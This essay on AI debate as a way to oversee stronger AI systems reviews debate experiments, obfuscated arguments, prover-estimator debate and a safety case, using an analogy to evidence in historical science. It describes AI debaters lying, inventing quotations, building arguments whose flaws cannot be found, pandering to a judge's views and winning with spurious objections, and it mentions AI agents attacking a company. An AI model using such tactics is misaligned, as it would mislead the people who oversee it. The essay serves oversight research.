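Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, using a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to act as the judge and name a digit from only six pixels, picked at random from its strokes. Without debaters, the judge named the right digit from random pixels 59.4% of the time.

In the debate, two AI players saw the whole image. The honest player named the true digit and the liar named a different one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Neither player could change a pixel, but each could choose which ones to reveal. Before every move, the players simulated thousands of ways the game might continue and used the judge to score the results.

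The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. When the judge saw only four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2% without a debate, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time. The test was hard on the honest player because Irving and colleagues replayed each image with all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

Much of this success came from making the liar choose a digit in advance. When the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Critics of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis similarly complained that its proponents never settled on one account of what had struck the Earth.

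A pixel is like a trace that nobody can forge. Once the honest player reveals it, the liar has to accept it, as defenders of the volcanic hypothesis had to accept the shocked quartz. But genuine pixels can still mislead. The judge learned from randomly chosen pixels, while the liar picks those that look most like the false digit, so the judge will tend to give them too much weight.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only pixels that belonged to a stroke. A 5 differs from an 8 mostly by having a gap where the 8 has ink, and the honest player could not show the judge that blank spot, even though it would have ruled out an 8.

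A debater can also benefit from a pixel without revealing it. In the game with the cat photograph, Alice can state the colour of a pixel. If Bob knows she is lying, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he leaves it hidden, the judge can take his silence as agreement. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but left formal tests to others.

### Quotations from a hidden story

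Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, replaced the picture with a science fiction story. Each story came with a difficult question and two possible answers, one of them correct. Only the debaters had read the story. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer, and in 91% of the debates they started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

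The 19 participants, most of them experienced student debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate.

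The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended 90% confident in one answer scored −0.25 if it was correct and −3.42 if it was wrong, while answering 50% at the start scored −1. Judges therefore had good reason to report their real confidence and to stop once another round seemed unlikely to help.

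Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, where the adviser's answer was wrong half the time. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and that calculation assumes the sessions were independent, although some shared a story or a question. The researchers added the consultancies four months after the debates started, with a somewhat different group of participants.

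The debates needed less evidence, revealing 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for the consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters don't have to support every point with a quotation. Bob's silence about the pixel has the same effect.

The errors fit this explanation. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to draw out the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater can supply that evidence, but it only helps the judge if the debater quotes it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had neglected important evidence from the story.

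Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 used the story poorly, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

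Judges' accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, so judges must have accepted honest consultants' answers about 88% of the time to reach 74% accuracy overall. If consultants were right nine times in ten and judges behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 85%, roughly the same as in the debates, but judges would still accept 40% of the wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept an answer from a single AI model is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

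### Debates between better AI systems

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters. In their main tests, GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words.

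AI judges were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between 48% and 92.5%. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The researchers had kept these 21 people from an original 30, partly because their answers agreed with one another's, so less careful judges might do worse.

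Khan and colleagues also had each AI debater argue both answers, which nobody did in the COVID-19 debate. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models, so judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same hidden-story design and also swaps the answers, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

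Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit from debates about stories from the same collection. Those debates had only one or two turns, and the judges could look at the story briefly. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their success to longer debates, to judges who could not read the story, and to letting the judges ask questions. The results of Khan and colleagues make two of these reasons less likely, because their human judges did equally well with and without questions, and their AI judges did no better after more than two rounds. The most likely reason is therefore that the judges could not read the story.

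### What the verified quotations contributed

In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, software checked every quotation against the story. It marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified quotations. To find out how much these mattered, the researchers ran debates and consultancies with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both.

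The AI judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations and least accurate when it saw only their arguments. Without quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge in this test, and human judges might have needed more explanation to make sense of the quotations. Still, the result suggests that much of the honest debater's advantage came from evidence the judge could trust.

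Verifying a quote shows that the words appear in the story, not that they are true in it. A dishonest debater could quote a character who is lying, or end a quote just before a sentence that changes its meaning. An opponent who knows the story can quote that next sentence, whereas a judge questioning a single consultant has to suspect, without help, that it exists.

Some AI debaters invented quotations, and the weaker models did so more often. The software marked these quotations as unverified, but AI judges sometimes believed them anyway. Khan and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They wrote that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

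### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which judges are more likely to have prior opinions than on the plot of an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The debaters, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, received relevant sources and had to cite them. A citation is weaker evidence than a verified quotation because it identifies the claimed source but doesn't show whether that source supports the claim.

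Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Among the sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

Debate helped judges with mainstream views mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. The published figures imply that debates corrected about 43% of these judges' initial mistakes and consultancies about 42%. But of the judges who started with the right answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy.

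A single consultant could be very persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Judges changed sides 75% of the time when they were wrong and a correct consultant argued against them, and 51% of the time when they were right and an incorrect consultant did. A change of mind was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when the consultant was right, so it is weak evidence that the consultant was right.

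Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. Those told to imitate particular people and their beliefs were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 69.8% for those without such instructions. An AI judge may have learned the relevant facts in training, so its accuracy is harder to attribute to the debate. The tests on climate claims used only AI judges, so the results for human judges come only from claims about COVID-19.

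In the newest experiment with human judges, published in October 2026, the debaters had no hidden source to quote. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about and divided each into ten narrower claims. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

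The rise in these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only made everyone unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points, more than half of the improvement. The consultancy judges started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy. The debate judges' final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy judges'.

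Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different claim from the one they had read about, to see whether the correction would carry over to the wider subject. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that it did. But the uncertainty range is 49% to 67%, so these judges may have done no better than chance.

Judges tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. In a larger group that included judges who later discussed the debates, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy.

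Some of the AI judges were less accurate after reading a debate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small Google model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a subject, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Both changes were small, and both were towards the belief it started with.

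Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The results in the table are consistent with this, but the studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

| Experiment | Evidence the judge received | Accuracy alone or beforehand | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | True pixels | 59% | Not tested | 89% |
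| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Certified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Certified quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Verified quotations | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Cited sources | 61% before consultancy, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
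| Carro and colleagues, 2026, human judges | Arguments | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

### Debaters with beliefs of their own

In most of these experiments, the honest debater is the one with the correct answer. It may not believe that answer, and its opponent may believe the wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate belief from correctness. They asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently.

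Before a debate, researchers told each model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they defended their stated beliefs. Even so, another AI model rated their arguments against those beliefs as better written, especially for clarity and relevance.

Sincere arguments were more persuasive, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder, but this experiment can't show that debate leads a judge to the truth. The questions had no agreed answers, so there was no accuracy to measure. The debaters also had no private information, only more general ability than the judge, which was also an AI model. The models' choice of sides may be a problem for the original protocol, in which debaters pick their own answers. If both prefer whatever the judge already believes,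 they may agree on a mistake that nobody challenges.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Debate has worked less well on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In 2024 a team led by Zachary Kenton tested it on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic, with judges less capable than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in these tests than in the hidden-story experiments. Carro and colleagues report that, without hidden information, debate was little better than asking the judge directly, and that it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

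Two studies from 2026 help explain when debate can still work under these conditions. Elasky and colleagues found a benefit in three pairings, where debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which a critic could expose by naming an input that made a program fail or an example that contradicted a proposed solution to a puzzle.

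A failing input works much like a revealed pixel, because once the critic names it, the judge can check it without trusting the critic. Nothing was hidden, so the judge could have found the input without help, but would have had to search for it. Removing all the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one good objection. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken.

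The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems, where a judge can also check individual steps. Their model reached 72.6% accuracy when it learned from the judge alone, 74.7% when it learned from debates, and 77.3% when it learned from an automatic answer checker. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge alone and the checker. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

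The word limit that kept critics from overwhelming the judge also stopped them from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and others, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections even though the solver's accuracy improved. These results are the most relevant for developers who want to train models with debate, but mathematics is an unusually favourable subject because the evidence needed to settle a dispute is always available.

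### Disputed, forged and missing evidence

None of these experiments tests a judge on evidence as difficult as that in the Piltdown, Younger Dryas or COVID-19 cases, because the researchers chose questions that the evidence could answer. Khan and colleagues kept a question about a story only if everyone who read the story without a time limit chose the same answer and found the question unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues selected claims that reliable sources could settle. High accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how well judges would do when the decisive trace is gone.

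An experimenter could find out whether debate makes judges overconfident about questions that nobody can answer by deleting the decisive passage from a story before the debaters read it. A judge's best answer would then be close to 50%. Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, a judge who answered 50% at once would score −1. A judge who was persuaded by a skilled debater to answer 90%, and was right half the time, would average about −1.7 before any penalty for extra rounds.

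Modelling forgery would require a different change to the experiment. The quotation software never certified a false passage, so a judge could safely trust the wording of any quotation it certified. The arguments-only version had no document to examine, and in the detective debates of Liu and colleagues the debaters were told not to invent evidence. An experiment closer to the Piltdown case would let the dishonest debater occasionally get a false quotation certified, and let the honest debater point to signs of the forgery elsewhere in the story.

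Disputes about the evidence itself are harder to imitate. Everyone in the digit game agrees on the colour of a pixel, but the two laboratories in the Lubbock Lake test reported very different numbers of spherules in the same sample. An experimenter could give the debaters photographs of ambiguous grains, have each report a count, and let the judge inspect only a few of the photographs. The judge would then have to decide what counts as a spherule before deciding which debater was right.

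## When traces give the honest debater an advantage

The historical cases and the AI experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered. An imaginary debate lets us change one condition at a time. Alice argues that a river flood destroyed an ancient town, and Bob argues that a fire did. The flood was the true cause, so Alice is the honest debater. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

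The judge starts with even odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each trace. A debate can change which traces the judge sees and how well the judge understands them, but not what the traces imply.

Alice has six traces, such as silt in the wells and walls that all fell in the same direction. Each is four times as probable after a flood as after a fire. One alone would leave a 20% chance of fire, but all six give odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of a flood. These odds are correct only if the traces are independent and genuine, and if nobody has left out others that point to a fire.

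### Traces with a shared source

Bob discovers that three of the six traces come from one excavator's notebook. If the excavator had already decided there was a flood, he might have recorded all three regardless of what he found. A cautious judge would count them as one trace, which leaves four traces and odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1. Bob has reduced the odds by a factor of 16 without disputing any of the entries. Critics of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis could make a similar point about papers that share authors and methods.

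A shared cause can either allow the judge to multiply the ratios or prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains that, under this principle, a common cause makes its effects conditionally independent. If only the flood connects the silt with the fallen walls, the two are independent once the judge assumes a flood. But the three entries also share a notebook, so even if the judge assumes a fire, a mistake in one entry makes a mistake in the next more likely.

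Traces can also match without a shared cause. Sober (1984), in *Common Cause Explanation*, examined the idea that we should not attribute matching events to coincidence. In his best-known counterexample, which gave *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* its title, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rose over a long period. High values of one therefore went with high values of the other, although nothing connected them. Two substances that both increase gradually through a lake core could match in the same way. A sharp peak of both in one thin layer would be better evidence of a single event, though slow sedimentation can produce that too.

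Two reports from the same laboratory can be stronger evidence than two from separate laboratories. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found this result, which Claveau and Grenier discuss in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a reliable laboratory always reports correctly and an unreliable one reports at random. Suppose a laboratory has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports river silt 20% of the time whatever is in the sample. One report of silt then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Two reports have a ratio of about 5 if they come from separate laboratories, but about 7 if they come from the same one. An unreliable laboratory would seldom report silt twice in a row by chance, so the repetition is evidence that the laboratory is reliable.

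Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction. For example, a laboratory with a dirty sieve will find silt every time. If so, a second report from the same laboratory adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 2.25 and separate laboratories are again better. Claveau still found exceptions when laboratories shared some of their possible errors, but only if each had at least an 82% chance of being unreliable.

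Claveau and Grenier later found an exception that can arise even when the laboratories are probably reliable. Suppose that a fire would never leave freshwater shells in the town, and that a flood would leave them half the time. Each laboratory has a 90% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports shells half the time. If two laboratories both report shells, the ratio is 181. If the second laboratory instead reports a different trace with the same properties, the ratio is only 100. The main doubt about such a distinctive trace is whether it is really there, and a second test of the same trace checks this directly. An honest debater with a trace as distinctive as shocked quartz may therefore gain more from a second laboratory's confirmation than from another kind of trace.

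Claveau and Grenier conclude that variety of evidence is a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that these models also simplify unreliability by treating an unreliable source as giving no relevant information, whereas a real laboratory with poor equipment usually gives some.

### A planted trace

Alice finds a museum box labelled as soil from the town's floors. It contains river silt and freshwater shells. The chance of finding such a box is 0.9 if there was a flood and 0.001 if there was a fire, so the likelihood ratio is 900 in favour of a flood.

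Bob replies that the box has stood in an unlocked storeroom for fifty years. If the town burned, there is a 5% chance that somebody planted the shells. The chance of finding them after a fire is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.051, and the ratio falls to about 18. A fuller box would hardly raise the ratio, since a 5% chance of planting limits it to 20.

A second box from the same storeroom does not help either. If a forger would have planted both boxes and a real flood would have left each with probability 0.9, the ratio for the pair is about 16. The second Piltdown find had the same weakness.

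The judge can recover some of the lost strength of the evidence by inspecting the box. If an inspection would expose 90% of forgeries and the shells pass it, the ratio rises from 18 to about 150. Alice could also look for a trace the forger could not have reached, such as silt in a well that nobody had opened until this year. If that silt has a ratio of 20, it raises the combined ratio from 18 to about 350.

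The chance of forgery depends on how easy it is. An AI debater can invent a document with almost no effort. If a debater on the wrong side would do so nine times out of ten, the ratio of 900 falls to 1, and the judge learns nothing from the document.

### What each side leaves out

Genuine traces can mislead if a debater chooses which ones to show. Suppose the site contains 20 independent traces, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the true cause. On average, 14 will point to the flood and 6 to a fire. Each trace that points to a fire has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favor of a fire, since a trace is 70% likely to point to a fire if there was one and 30% likely if there was not.

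If Bob is the judge's only adviser and shows three traces that point to a fire, a naive judge will calculate odds of about 13 to 1 for a fire. But a flooded site has a 96% chance of containing at least three such traces. Bob could nearly always find three to show even at a flooded site, so the fact that he shows them is almost no evidence of a fire.

A shrewd judge might not need Alice if the judge knows that there are 20 traces, that Bob can show all of them, and that Bob wants the judge to conclude there was a fire. If Bob shows only 6, the judge can infer that the other 14 point to a flood. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed. The judge of an AI debate is rarely that well informed, because nobody can give the judge a list of all the evidence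 that exists.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Alice then has good reason to show the 14 traces that Bob left out. The judge can add up what each of them shows, 14 traces against 6, and reach odds of about 880 to 1 for a flood without guessing at anyone's motives.

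The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition behind this result, which is that somebody must want the decision-maker to know the truth, whatever it is. The condition holds if a flood or a fire destroyed the town. But if an earthquake did, neither Alice nor Bob would gain by revealing it, and the judge might never hear of it. Similarly, almost nobody in the Piltdown dispute had reason to argue that the bones were fakes.

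The result also requires that a party can hide evidence but not invent it. If Bob can make up traces, he can match Alice's 14 with 14 of his own.

Alice must also be able to find what Bob left out. If each debater misses half of the traces that would help, Alice shows 7 and Bob shows 3, which still gives odds of about 30 to 1 for a flood. If only Alice misses half, she shows 7 against his 6, and the odds are barely more than 2 to 1. An honest debater can therefore miss traces and keep a clear advantage, as long as she isn't much less thorough than her opponent. Many of the wrong verdicts in the human debates of Michael and colleagues came after the honest debater failed to present evidence that would have helped.

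Thoroughness also determines what the judge can infer from silence. Suppose Bob says the wells contain no silt and Alice does not reply. If Alice had a 90% chance of noticing any silt, her silence is ten times as probable when there is no silt as when there is some. If she had only a 10% chance, her silence is about 1.1 times as probable.

Limiting a debate's length can hide the honest side's advantage. If each debater may show only three traces, both show three and the judge sees a tie. If each may show ten, Bob usually runs out, because the chance that ten traces point to a fire is only about 5%. A limit does less harm if Alice has one very strong trace, because she can show it first. But if her case depends on many weak traces, the debate must be long enough for Bob to run out. A debate without a limit can reward volume, as Kenton and colleagues found. Limiting the length of each point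 but allowing many points might prevent this and still let the judge see which side has more evidence.

Costs like these can also change what parties choose to reveal. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies parties who start with different beliefs. Roughly, each party expects further information to bring the decision-maker closer to its own view. If revealing evidence is costly, each party therefore has less reason to reveal its own when it expects the other to reveal something, and adding a party can leave the decision-maker worse off. In the model, this does not happen when hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead. An AI debate should therefore make it easy to show a genuine trace and hard to hide or fake one.

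### Chains and convergent lines

Bob now argues that the town burned because of a drought. His argument has ten steps, from low rainfall to dry roofs to a spark from a kiln, and each step is 95% reliable. If the steps are independent and all of them must hold, the argument holds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Alice's six traces do not depend on one another. If Bob shows that the silt in the wells came from a later storm, she still has five traces and odds of 1,024 to 1. A case made of ten independent lines of evidence, each 95% reliable, would hold 99.9% of the time if only seven of them had to be right.

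Each of Alice's traces also depends on a short chain of reasoning. The silt in the wells is evidence of a flood only if the wells were open at the time and the silt matches the river's. Her case is strong because the six chains have different steps. If all six relied on the same map of the river's old course, an error in the map could weaken all six.

Because the difference is so large, a dishonest debater has reason to hide it. Bob could present his ten steps as "ten reasons" to believe in a fire, or claim that Alice's whole case fails because she lost one trace. The judge can check either claim by asking how much of the argument would remain if a particular point were false.

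### When nobody can find the broken link

Long chains are especially dangerous in debates between well-matched opponents. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics questions, including some about icebergs and a ball on a string. A debater defending the wrong answer could often produce an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side could locate.

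Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the assigned answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process with further claims. If the answer is wrong, about half of the smaller claims will be false. After enough repetitions, the debater has enough plausible false claims to imply almost anything.

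Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written down. For the honest side to win on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. In both cases, one debater says that each step is very likely to be right, the other says that there must be an error somewhere, and the judge checks a step and finds nothing wrong.

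The honest debater's failure to point to a flaw is then no evidence that the argument is sound, because neither side could have found one. If the honest debater could convince the judge that any flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find, the judge could treat the two arguments differently. But the debater may know this only from long experience, which is hard to convey in a debate.

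Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if random checks would expose its flaws. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it fails only when it contains many flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 at random. If a single false step ruins the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding that step. If the argument fails only when at least 200 steps are false, the judge has about a 99% chance of finding one of them.

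An argument of the second kind has the same structure as a convergent case about the past. This shared structure is the best theoretical reason to expect the comparison with historical science to hold. But Barnes and Christiano also thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check in this way.

Writing out the whole argument would avoid the problem but is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version the system uses is short. The debaters therefore have to direct the judge to one small part of the argument.

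Arguments about traces can have the same problem when interpreting a trace requires a long calculation. In the COVID-19 dispute, an error in computer code inflated the published odds for two separate jumps from animals to humans. A judge who could not examine the code would have had no reason to doubt those odds.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets the honest side win without finding the flaw in a dishonest argument. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it thinks is wrong, argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part into smaller ones. This continues until a human judge can decide the last part directly.

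In each round, the prover earns more if it correctly names the direction of the estimator's error and the error is large. Suppose a dishonest prover splits its argument into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will therefore probably pick a true part, for which the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

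An honest prover wins if it knows the correct answer to every part of its argument and the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority disappears only if a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed. If a quarter of them, chosen at random, are flawed, each has a 25% chance of being flawed and the majority is certain to disappear. The conclusion is then four times as likely to change as any one of those studies is to be flawed, so ρ is 4.

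When all the parts count equally, ρ is the number of parts divided by the number that must fail to overturn the conclusion. Bob's chain has ten parts and fails if any one of them fails, so its ρ is 10. If the judge needs odds of at least 50 to 1 to accept a flood, Alice's case survives the loss of any three of her six traces, because the other three still give 64 to 1. It fails if she loses four, so her ρ is 6/4, or 1.5.

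The difference grows quickly when debaters split an argument repeatedly. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is about 8 debates if ρ is 1.5 and 100,000 if ρ is 10, ignoring constant factors.

The first version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses a stricter definition that allows the errors to be connected in any way. This is the right precaution for traces. If each of Alice's six traces had an unrelated 5% chance of being worthless, the chance of her losing four or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. If the errors could be connected, as they were in the notebook, that chance could be as high as 7.5%. A long list of doubtful markers is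 still weak evidence, because a small ρ helps little when ε is large.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also expect ρ to be small when the truth depends on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. This comes close to the comparison with historical science, but they support it with the imagined drug review rather than a real dispute. A true argument that depends on every step, such as a mathematical proof, may be unstable, in which case the protocol rejects it. They accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same form. They suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and using this kind of debate for other claims.

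The guarantee against a dishonest prover does not need stability, but it holds only on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. It also assumes that the human judge decides the last part correctly. Its upper bound on the computation an estimator might need grows more than eightfold with each extra part per round, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing one by its method requires the true answers. Whether training would find such an estimator is an open question.

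### The gap in the safety case

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also published in a shorter form, depends on solving this problem. It compares debate with an impossibly long process in which a judge considers every argument and counterargument to the end. To rely on debate, a developer has to show that the full process would usually reach the truth, and that debate gives nearly the same answers with far less work. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, because the full process would expose the hidden flaw and a short debate might not.

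The safety case relies on a protocol like the prover-estimator one, so it also relies on stability. In 2025 it was unclear how to support that assumption, and the safety case left the evidence box for it blank. For questions about the past, a developer could begin to fill the box by counting how many traces the winning side in settled disputes could have lost and still won.

UK AISI points out that a debater might also define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. Critics in the Younger Dryas dispute said the definition of a spherule had shifted in a similar way. Barnes and Christiano's remedy, which prover-estimator debate lacks, is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't fit its answer to the later debate because it has no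 record of it.

### Where the analogy fails

Fossilisation destroyed most of the evidence about dinosaurs, but the loss was not designed to mislead palaeontologists. In the flood example, decay would remove traces on both sides, and Alice's advantage would shrink without disappearing. A dishonest debater, by contrast, hides only what helps the honest side, and may adapt to the judge, as the Piltdown forger may have done with the canine tooth.

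Scientists can also collect new evidence over decades. Even the debate in the safety case, which would take more resources than anyone could supply, would only examine arguments about the evidence the debaters already had. It could not have produced the sea-floor measurements that helped settle the dispute over continental drift.

Scientists sometimes know more than they can put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano think the questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident far outnumber those for which the expert could write an argument that a layperson could check. A palaeontologist who has handled thousands of bones may recognise one at a glance. An AI system that has learned to do the same may lose a debate even when it is right.

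Some questions have no traces of this kind. If the question is whether a river will flood next year, there is no silt to examine yet. A debater who predicts a flood has to argue from causes, such as snow in the mountains and the state of the banks. A prediction that needs ten things to happen in order is a chain, and it fails if any one of them doesn't happen. An advantage of forecasts over claims about the past is that people can eventually see whether they were right.

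No physical trace could show whether the survivors should have rebuilt the town in the same place, although traces might show what happened when they did. Buhl and colleagues left value judgments out of the tasks their safety case covers. A mathematical claim has no physical traces either, because no event made it true. The evidence for it is usually a proof. Any step of a proof can be wrong, but a judge or a computer can often check the steps one at a time.

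The past behaviour of AI systems is a better fit because it leaves records. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. METR could not observe the agents' motives directly, so it had to infer them by asking which explanation best fitted the records the agents had left.

### The cases compared

The table sets the cases against the conditions in the model. The last row is the obfuscated argument that a large number is prime.

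| Case | Traces that favour one answer | Independence | Protection against false or misread traces | Ability to find what was left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass under the refrigerator | None left that a detective could read | Does not arise | Does not arise | None, after someone swept up the rest | Undecided |
| End-Cretaceous impact | Shocked quartz and a matching crater | Good, with different methods and assumptions | Good, with samples from many parts of the world | Good, over about a decade | Geologists accepted the impact, but some dispute that it was the only cause of the extinction |
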